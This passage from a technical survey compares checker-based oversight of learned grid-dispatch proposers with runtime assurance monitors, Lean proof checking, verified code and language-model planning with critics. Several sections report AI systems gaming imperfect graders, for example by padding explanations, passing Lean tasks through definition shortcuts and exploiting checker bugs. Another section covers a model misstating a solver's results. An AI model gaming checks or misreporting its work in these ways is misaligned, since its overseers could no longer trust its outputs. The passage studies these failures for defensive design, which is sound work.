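The best evidence on how far this effect can go comes from language models trained against imperfect automatic graders. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. They could score the explanations exactly because a program could work out which facts mattered. Training on the exact score raised the model's average on new policies from 0.731 to 0.871. They then used a grader that tested only whether the cited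 facts were enough to determine the decision. That grader's score reached 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight facts where three were enough. In ten further runs, training on this grader always gave a worse result than training on the exact score, though the size of the difference varied.

A grader can apply its rules correctly and still mislead. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with graders that checked each answer against a list of points it should contain. When the grader was weak, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited points in medical answers early in training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But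 the strong grader did not help with qualities missing from the list. Judges who used the list preferred the trained model, while those who did not use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Some flawed graders do less harm. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the view that noisy grading mainly slows learning, as long as the grades still carry useful information. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a stronger counterexample because the grading errors were not random. The tests used to train its code-writing models consistently accepted certain wrong programs, yet the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat and the models improved.

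One possible explanation is that those errors were specific to individual tasks, so exploiting one gained nothing on the next, whereas padding worked on every question. A missing line limit is probably closer to padding, since the same small shift in output exploits it in every congested hour. However, we should not expect the percentages from language models to apply to dispatch.

Arunkumar and colleagues also show how to audit a grader before training. They gave each grader pairs of explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The grader that encouraged padding preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs. A grid engineer could do the same with pairs of plans, but would need a fuller specification than the checker's to judge which plan is worse. In their task, deleting the most important of eight policy rules changed 10% of all decisions, and an audit without the complete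 policy would not have detected these changes.

Engineers can keep one check out of training. They might train on the DC check and test each new version under AC physics with line failures. If the pass rate rises on the DC check and falls on the AC check, the trained network is probably exploiting something the DC check omits. Engineers should not use the AC check to choose among many versions, because one may pass by luck, as with repeated tries against a statistical check.

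### When accepted plans become training data

Training a system on its own answers can be useful. In each round of training, Chen and colleagues store the plans their optimization step produces and reuse them as targets for ten further passes. The targets improve as the network improves. Reusing these plans works because the optimization step corrects each one before the program stores it. They also limit training to one week, so an operator could update the network weekly with new data.

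The risk is greater if the operator stores whatever the checker accepted. Errors in cost can't build up as long as the checker compares every plan with a fresh lower bound. With a 1% tolerance, plans accepted from the hundredth version are still within 1% of the optimum. If the checker instead allowed each version's plans to cost 1% more than the previous version's, weekly updates could raise costs by 68% in a year.

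The check cannot catch errors outside its specification. A plan that breaks an unlisted limit enters the training data as a correct example, and the next version of the model learns to imitate it. The plans also affect what the operator can learn from the grid. If they never load a line heavily, the operator gets no evidence of how that line behaves near its limit.

Storing only accepted proposals also removes the cases that the network most needs training on. Suppose 5% of hours are congested, and the checker rejects 60% of proposals in those hours and 1% in the rest. Congested hours then make up 2.1% of the stored data. If the next version does worse in congested hours and the checker rejects 80% of its proposals there, their share falls to about 1.1%.

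The operator can prevent this by storing the fallback's answers for refused cases and labelling each plan with its source. It can also solve a random sample of hours from scratch, whether or not the checker accepted a proposal, and add those answers to the training data. Engineers should test each new version on a fixed set of difficult hours, using reference plans that no proposer helped to produce.

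## Comparison with safety monitors in aircraft, robots and vehicles

A vehicle can't stop instantly, so each command limits what its controller can do next. Engineers who supervise an untrusted controller therefore have to know which situations the vehicle can still recover from. Being able to recover is the viability condition that Wan and colleagues set for allowed actions.

In **runtime assurance**, an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the machine, and a trusted mechanism overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the machine can also keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't yet broken a rule against collisions, but it can no longer avoid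 one.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Sha's Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller, a trusted controller and a monitor. At each decision:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to by the next decision.
3. If the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
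4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over until the machine is safely away from the limit.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 40 m here. A state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away.

The monitor checks the controller's proposal every half second, and the wall is now 52 m away. If the controller proposes holding the speed, the vehicle will be 42 m from the wall at the next check and can still stop, so the monitor accepts. If the controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the vehicle will be 41.75 m away at 21 m/s and will need 44.1 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the trusted controller brakes.

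Each accepted command leaves the vehicle in a recoverable state, and so does braking, so a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state never hits the wall, whatever the untrusted controller proposes. But the set of recoverable states depends on the trusted controller. If the trusted controller braked at only 4 m/s², the vehicle would need 50 m to stop, and the monitor would have to reject even a command to hold the current speed.

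For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance or have the monitor simulate the trusted controller from each predicted state. Hobbs and colleagues note that sets calculated in advance are often much smaller than they need to be, while simulations become less accurate the further ahead they run.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural network, the untrusted controller, and the safety software in separate virtual machines on one chip. The safety software handles the sensors and motors, so the network's commands can reach the motors only through it. It can also switch to the trusted controller when the network misses a deadline.

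### Shields for reinforcement learning

A **shield** blocks unsafe actions while a system learns by trial and error, and it can stay in place afterwards. It allows an action only if some sequence of later actions could still avoid harm. Simplex is stricter because it requires one particular trusted controller to be able to recover.

Suppose a road consists of cells, and a vehicle's speed is the number of cells it moves per step. Before each move, it can change its speed by at most one. It is moving at speed 2 with five free cells before a wall. If it speeds up to 3, it moves three cells and has two left. Braking to 2 uses both, and braking to 1 on the next step puts it into the wall.

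A rule that blocked only immediate collisions would have allowed the vehicle to speed up. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about repairing neural networks, where the action that caused a collision may come many steps earlier.

To find the dangerous states, a program starts a list with the collision states. It adds every state from which all actions lead to a state already on the list, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield then blocks any action that leads to a listed state. In this example, the vehicle may choose a new speed s only if it has at least s(s + 1)/2 free cells. Speed 3 needs six free cells, more than the vehicle has, so the shield blocks it, but the learner can still choose between holding its speed and braking.

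The calculation is practical when there are few states. For machines with many continuous variables, computing the list may take too much time or memory, and Kresse and colleagues note that no method can compute it exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switches.

### Control-barrier filters

A **control-barrier filter** adjusts commands gradually as the machine approaches a limit. The designer chooses a function h that measures the remaining safety margin and is negative outside the safe region. The filter allows only commands for which

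dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant, and normally picks the allowed command closest to the proposed one. The margin can then shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

For the vehicle and the wall, the margin is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/2a. If the vehicle accelerates at rate u, the margin changes at rate −v − vu/a, so the condition becomes

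u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, with γ = 0.5 per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | Margin | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The choice of h matters. If h were simply the distance d to the wall, the condition would require v ≤ γd. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s at that limit would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice what its brakes can deliver.

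Finding a valid h for a complex machine with limited brakes or motors is still an open problem, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that the filter usually has to solve an optimization problem in every control cycle. The problem may have no solution if limits conflict, and for some machines the filter may not solve it in time. Near the boundary, the filter can also switch on and off rapidly and wear out the motors.

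### Two aircraft systems and a delivery robot

According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths result from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on the F-16 since 2014, uses the Simplex approach with the pilot as the untrusted controller. It repeatedly simulates one recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, and compares the resulting path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre.

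In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes.

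Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers of an automatic recovery system for aircraft decided when it should act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their timing, the designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

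The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, so its protection depends on the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off, in which case even a stricter system would give no protection.

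Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state. The turn must stay within every limit and end in a state known to be safe, and the smallest margin along the way is h. The system then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

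command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × turn, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

At the boundary, λ is 1 and the turn takes over completely. In the wall example, with β = 0.05 per metre, a margin of 20 m gives λ = 0.37. If the driver asks to accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle instead brakes at about 0.6 m/s². This design is based on control-barrier theory but needs neither the derivative of h nor an optimization in flight.

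The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The system passed all 14 tests over five flights, though the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the model simplified the aircraft's response. The system also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bounced gently while the pilot pushed against it. Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence, so the case for the system still depends largely on its proof and the accuracy of its model.

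Jäger and colleagues used a Simplex monitor on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The monitor could hand control to either of two trusted controllers. Calculating in advance which states each controller could recover from took about 100 minutes per controller. On the robot, each check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a control cycle of 50 milliseconds.

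In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one cycle ahead kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, despite injected faults. On the real robot, the same rule allowed deviations of up to 11.4 m. Predicting 15 cycles ahead kept deviations below 0.69 m, but the team found that margin by experiment, not proof. With a neural network in control and predictions 12 cycles ahead, the robot stayed within 0.42 m in three runs, though the analysis left out the start and finish.

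### What carries over to the grid

| | Vehicles and aircraft | Grid dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Often short, with much of the surroundings left out | Long, and mostly written as equations |
| Fallback | A controller shown to work from every recoverable state | A solver, which can find a plan only if one exists |
| Time to check | 50 milliseconds per cycle for the robot | Up to five minutes, shared with the fallback |
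| What past choices limit | Position and speed | Generator outputs, and which units can run |

A vehicle that switches to its fallback usually has to abandon its task, because it must brake or turn away. On the grid, the solver's plan is normally at least as good as the proposal, so rejecting a proposal unnecessarily wastes only computing time. A grid checker can therefore be much stricter than Auto GCAS.

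However, a Simplex controller comes with an argument that it can always take over, which a solver lacks. The certified gap of Klamkin and colleagues covers each demand pattern separately, so it does not show that generators can move from one accepted plan to the next.

Take the earlier example of a ramp limit, in which unit C is off, demand rises from 150 to 190 MW over an hour, and unit B can raise its output by only 30 MW per hour. Suppose that demand rises steadily, dispatch runs every five minutes, and A can change its output freely. B can then rise by r = 2.5 MW per interval. If its current output is b and demand k intervals from now will be D_k, the two units can meet that demand only if 100 + b + kr ≥ D_k. Looking ahead over every interval gives

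b ≥ max over k of (D_k − 100 − kr)

This minimum output plays the same role as the stopping distance in the wall example. The table shows the lowest output that each check would accept from B, and the shortage after an hour even if B then rises as fast as it can:

| How far the check looks ahead | Lowest accepted output from B | Shortage after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Current interval only | 50 MW | 10 MW |
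| 15 minutes | 52.5 MW | 7.5 MW |
| One hour | 60 MW | None |

A is cheaper than B, so a cost-minimizing proposer will choose the lowest accepted output for B. With the shortest check, demand exceeds supply by 0.8 MW after five minutes. Running the solver then doesn't help, because no feasible plan remains. Starting B at 60 MW avoids the shortage. Over the hour, this costs about $160 more than the cheapest way of meeting demand in each interval would if B could ramp fast enough.

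The checker can test for recovery much as Auto GCAS does. Before accepting a proposal, it solves a linear program to look for a feasible plan for the next hour, starting from the outputs the proposal would produce. It stores any plan it finds. If the checker refuses the next proposal and the solver is late, the operator can follow the stored plan.

The stored plan must also end in a state from which the operator can continue, or the shortage may come after the hour ends. The test should cover the range of demand the operator wants to protect against. Unit commitment needs a longer look-ahead, because a unit the operator switches off may have to stay off for hours.

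### Overcautious monitors and learned perception

A monitor that intervenes too early can remove nearly all the benefit of a useful controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator with a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The monitor's detection method uses no machine learning and provably finds any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time for such obstacles.

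When the learned driving system was made to ignore an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. But when the obstacle was in the next lane, the monitor stopped the car unnecessarily, and the car finished only one run in ten. Letting the monitor use the learned system's lane detection raised this to seven in ten, still without a collision.

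That change puts a learned component inside the monitor. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the learned output neither feeds into the function being monitored nor depends on it. A missed obstacle then can't corrupt the lane information. They rule out outputs that the obstacle detector relies on, because one fault could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

The guarantee still assumes correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But if lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new monitor protects less well than the old one. Suppose a lane fault alone causes a driving failure 20% of the time, an unmonitored obstacle fault causes one 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the new monitor half the time. When both faults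 occur, Bansal and colleagues' formula gives a failure probability of 20% with the old monitor, 56% with the new one and 92% with none. In their test system, one network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so the two may fail together more often than separate systems would.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for perception software to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. The monitor can then respond cautiously, though frequent "unknown" reports would bring back the unnecessary stops.

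Adding trusted controllers can reduce overcaution because the system can then recover from more states. In simulation, the delivery robot drifted an average of 0.44 m from its path before the monitor intervened when two controllers were available, compared with about 0.40 m with either alone. But when the real robot predicted ten cycles ahead, only the version with two controllers exceeded the 1 m limit, by up to 11 cm.

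The monitor can also return the reason for a rejection and request another proposal. In a second simulator, Bansal and colleagues sent the location of the missed obstacle back to the planner, which then completed 29 of 39 runs. A dispatch checker could likewise return the list of broken limits and allow one revised plan before using the solver, as long as the solver would still have enough time to finish.

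## Comparison with proof checking, verified software and language-model planning

Unlike grid operators, mathematicians have no five-minute deadline. If a checker rejects a proposed proof, the statement stays unproved, so mathematicians need no fallback and can make the checker as strict as they like.

### How Lean accepts a proof

A **proof assistant** is a program that checks proofs written as code. In Lean, which many recent AI-written proofs use, each statement is a type, meaning a description of what would count as evidence for it, and a proof is data that fits the description. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function that takes a number and evidence that it is a multiple of 4, and returns evidence that it is even. Given 12 and the fact that 12 = 4 × 3, the function returns a proof that 12 is even. Lean rejects code that gives the function 10 and the fact that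 10 = 5 × 2, because that evidence has the wrong type.

People rarely write this data by hand. They call tactics, programs that search for the next steps and can be long and complicated. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic outputs proof data, which then goes to the **kernel**, a small program that only checks such data. Because tactics only propose proofs and the kernel checks them, a bug in a tactic can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

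The kernel checks a proof written by an AI system the same way it checks one produced by a tactic. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), for which AI agents helped write the proofs, notes that the kernel applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it.

The kernel is still part of the trusted base, and it can have bugs. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe one, repaired in July, that let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out that other programs can recheck exported proof data. One of these, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. A second checker therefore protects better against accidents than against a proposer that searches for weaknesses.

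### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly could, according to the equations, reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents had a proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

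The group exchanged 2.7 million messages. The kernel rejects the same invalid proof every time, so repeated attempts did not make a false acceptance more likely unless one of them triggered a bug.

The kernel checks the proof against the statement as written in Lean. The official prize problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Someone who hears only that the equations "blow up" might assume that this happens without an outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* remarks that the published details narrowed the claim. The result still settles the prize problem, because the official wording allows a force. A person must compare the Lean statement with the official problem to tell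 which question the proof answers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this comparison the crucial part of verification that humans must still do.

The Lean proof may also differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written proof. That would not affect the theorem that Lean checked, but readers could not use the Lean code to check the paper's explanation. Hansen also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though people can still compare a particular written statement with a particular Lean theorem.

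### What people still have to read

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists questions to ask about a claimed proof. A computer can answer most of them, such as whether the code compiles and whether it uses only the standard axioms. The last question is whether the work proves what its author says it proves.

In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's example instead allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

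That mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author had required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one group of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof. A proposer that can write or choose the definitions controls part of the specification, as does a grid proposer that supplies the checker's list of constraints.

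Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof, but it requires an expert. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured ten results that OpenAI had released in August with Lean proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements used 218 definitions written specifically for them, even where Lean's shared library may have had a well-tested version, and someone has to compare each definition with its usual meaning. The project's own records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed".

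One of the ten, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a public dispute that the Lean proof did not settle. The statement was only 223 lines long, but four weeks later Kallel and El Louadi found no public record that a qualified specialist had read it and explained what it meant. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that separate work by Zhou has since confirmed that the conjecture is false, though Zhou's work does not reproduce OpenAI's stronger result.

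Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed error in any of the ten main results, but they did find one in the reviewing. An early audit reported that a formula in one proof was reversed. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. The reviewers' criticism was correct for the formula they were given, but that formula was not in the paper. A grid checker can similarly make a correct check against the wrong line limit.

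In a later release by OpenAI, some Lean statements were weaker than the claims in the corresponding papers. Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 cases in which the Lean code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

A successful proof can occasionally be evidence that the statement is right. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones. However, a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the statement false and so impossible to prove. Buzzard considers the proof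 by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This reasoning works only for errors that make a theorem false.

Some teams now treat reading the formal statements as a separate job. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), an author of the original mathematical paper helped the team audit the main statement and every definition it depends on. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) kept the statements in separate files so that reviewers could judge them without seeing the proofs. When reviewers corrected a shared statement, the coordinator reopened every review that depended on it. Grid operators could likewise reopen the reviews that depend on a market rule when that rule changes.

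### Compilers that someone checks after every run

A compiler translates a human-readable program into processor instructions, and often rearranges it to run faster. Proving that a compiler handles every possible program correctly takes a great deal of work, and each new version needs more proof. **Translation validation**, which Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced in 1998, checks each translation instead. After every run, a separate program tries to prove that the output behaves like the input.

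Suppose a compiler replaces x / 2 with a faster operation that shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right. For x = 8, both give 4. For x = −7, division in the programming language C rounds toward zero and gives −3, but the shift gives −4. A validator that treats x as an unknown can find this difference without trying every number. The compiler can then fall back on the slower division.

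CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses this method for one difficult step, deciding which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots. An unverified program proposes an assignment and a verified checker checks it, so developers can replace the program without redoing the proof.

Validators for large compilers have to limit what they check. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) built *Alive2* for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. *Alive2* checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss errors that appear in later ones. Running it on LLVM's own tests still revealed 47 new bugs.

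Translation validation avoids much of the trouble with specifications by using the original program as the specification, but a validated translation keeps any mistake in that program. Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, faced this limit with Linux kernel code that reads data from video cameras. The code had produced two memory errors of the same kind, with records dated 2008 and 2024. The company's method is to rewrite the code in Rust, a language with stronger memory protection, show that the new version behaves like the old one, and then verify that it is free of that kind of error. The last step is needed because the new code must behave differently from the old on inputs that caused a memory error.

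### AI-written code with proofs

An AI system can also write new code along with a proof that it meets a specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which contains 12,504 formal specifications. Models had to supply both the program and whatever the proof required:

| Language | Who does most of the proving | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | An automatic solver, with hints from the model | 82% |
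| Rust with the Verus verifier | An automatic solver, with hints from the model | 44% |
| Lean | The model | 27% |

The three languages had different sets of tasks, so the rates are not strictly comparable. They also date quickly. On an older Dafny test, where only the proof hints are missing from an existing program, the best rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. By 2026, AI systems were writing Lean proofs on a much larger scale. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores to compile it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that verifying critical software is easier than formalizing research mathematics and offers a clearer financial return.

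As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list of positive whole numbers, but the specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every entry. A program that returns the sum of the list meets this condition, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the result appear in the list.

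Language models have often made such mistakes when writing the specifications themselves. In *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 Lean programming tasks by Ye, Yan and colleagues, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of tasks, but a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for 51.0%. Its proofs succeeded in 3.6% of cases, though later systems have done better. A better prover does not fix a weak specification, and it can even hide the problem, since proving that code meets a weak specification is easier.

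Verified code also has to work with unverified code. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reported five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs promotes as formally verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified parts. Both statements can be true, so a user who relies on the whole library needs to know which parts the proof covers.

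### Planning with external critics

Planning problems written in ordinary language are harder to specify than either proofs or compiled programs. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a way to use language models for such planning problems in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The model suggests a plan, and external critics test it. If a critic finds an error, the program adds the error to the prompt and asks for another plan. Critics that enforce hard rules must be sound, meaning that any plan they pass obeys those rules. The model can help write the rules, but people have to approve them.

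In their experiments, GPT-4 had to list the moves that would turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Alone, it solved about a third of the problems. With a checker and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it solved 82%, and it solved 70% of problems about delivering packages. When the researchers replaced the names of the blocks and moves with unrelated words, leaving the underlying problems unchanged, it solved only about 10%. The checker rejected bad plans in every test, but it couldn't ensure that the model would propose good ones.

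A checker's feedback may matter less than the extra attempts. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4 to color maps so that no neighbors shared a color. Detailed criticism helped little more than asking again. Most of the gain came from a sound checker that accepted a correct answer when one appeared. When GPT-4 checked its own answers, it often rejected correct ones.

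In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, a later and stronger model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones without a checker. But when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it block problems with no solution, it returned an impossible plan in more than half of cases. A plan checker would reject all of those plans, but showing that no plan exists requires a separate certificate, as it does on the grid.

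More recently, Ma and colleagues tested a remedy on 107 realistic optimization tasks. Their system adds checks built from the original task description. It can also call a second AI agent, which starts without the first agent's notes and looks for rules that the existing checks miss. With the same language model, the share of tasks solved to an acceptable standard rose from 35.5% to 43.0%. The gain came from the easy and hard tasks, while the rate on medium ones stayed at 39.0%. The two systems compared may have used different amounts of computing. The team also used results from the same tasks to develop its system, so the improvement could be smaller on new tasks.

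### Checking a plan and checking the report of it

The rule used by Rojas and colleagues leaves all calculation to trusted tools. In one of their tests, an agent scheduled electric-car charging at a site limited to 50 kW. By calling a solver, the agent matched the best possible schedule and broke no hard limits on any of 20 days. The language model alone exceeded the site's limit and left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered.

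Diagnosing a grid with violations was harder. A second agent ran power flow calculations on 39 cases in which lost equipment had caused violations, then tried corrective actions. The calculations could confirm a repair, but the agent had to find it first. It fixed 17 of the cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%.

Even when the solver's answer is right, the model's description of it can be wrong. Suppose the solver returns the $4,300 plan for the three-generator system, with 100 MW from A and 50 MW from C, and the plan passes every check. The model's report then lists C's spare capacity as 20 MW, when it is only 10. An operator who relies on this could be 10 MW short if demand rises. Rojas and colleagues therefore add a **faithfulness check**, which compares every number in the report with the tool's output. If the check fails, the system must report the failure rather than guess.

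Checking a report's numbers against the solver's output does not catch every error. A report whose figures are all correct can still omit the one overloaded line, or include an untested claim that the plan can survive any line failure. An ordinary program can prevent the omission by copying all violations from the solver's output into a fixed table and leaving the model to write only the commentary.

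The model can also run the wrong study. If an engineer asks about losing line 17 and the model simulates the loss of line 7, the solver's result can be correct and the report can describe it accurately, but the answer is useless to the engineer. A similar error occurs in proof checking when a Lean theorem doesn't state what its author meant. Showing the engineer the exact inputs before the run gives them a chance to notice the mistake.

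Rojas and colleagues separate tools that only read or calculate from tools that change something, such as a generator's schedule. They recommend using the second kind only after simulation, rule checks or human approval. A misleading report can defeat those safeguards if it leads a person to approve a bad action, so the faithfulness check matters for safety as well as convenience.

### Guaranteed safe AI

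Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed extending the arrangement to AI in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that a stated harm has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring.

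Grid dispatch is a small example. The power flow equations are the world model, the line and generator limits are the specification, and the feasibility check is the verifier. The proposal would cover much more powerful AI systems in less orderly settings, for which nobody has yet written the equations.

Critics focus on the gap between a formal model and the thing it describes. Kallel and El Louadi trace the basic argument to Fetzer, who wrote in 1988 that a formal proof relates one formal object to another and cannot show that either matches a physical machine. Adding a second formal model doesn't help, because someone must then show that it matches the machine. Andrew Dickson applied a similar objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that people lack the detailed models and measurements needed for strong guarantees about things like human bodies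 and societies.

If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million when the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall limit is slightly above 1%. Lowering the proof's limit to one in ten million would hardly change the overall limit, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is incomplete.

Supporters, including Nora Ammann in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), reply that the guarantee was always relative to a model, as it is for bridges and aircraft. The model can allow a range of outcomes wide enough to contain the real one, so it doesn't have to predict everything. Monitors can also compare its predictions with events and switch to a safer mode when they diverge.

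The reply is strong for narrow technical systems. Engineers know the equations for a power line, can measure its load, and can leave a margin for what they don't know. Grosvenor and colleagues list guidance from nuclear, aviation and space bodies that places learned components behind independent checks, although much of it is drafts and research and does not form a single certification scheme. The reply is much weaker for a system that advises millions of people, because nobody has a model of how each answer will change what its reader does, and a margin wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful answer.

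The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. Its suggested uses included balancing an electricity grid. The programme funded work on mathematical languages for world models, on tools for writing and checking them, and on applications. In late 2025 it dropped a plan to give one organization £18 million to develop the machine-learning part, because general-purpose AI models were improving so quickly, and shifted its effort toward the mathematical tools. This shift is consistent with experience in mathematics, where AI systems became good at writing proofs before people had a reliable way to review what the proofs were about.

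### How the cases compare with the grid

| Case | Specification | Trusted base | Time limit | Fallback | What the proposer can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Limits and a cost tolerance | Checker, solver, grid model and data | About five minutes | The ordinary solver | Which acceptable plan runs, and who earns more |
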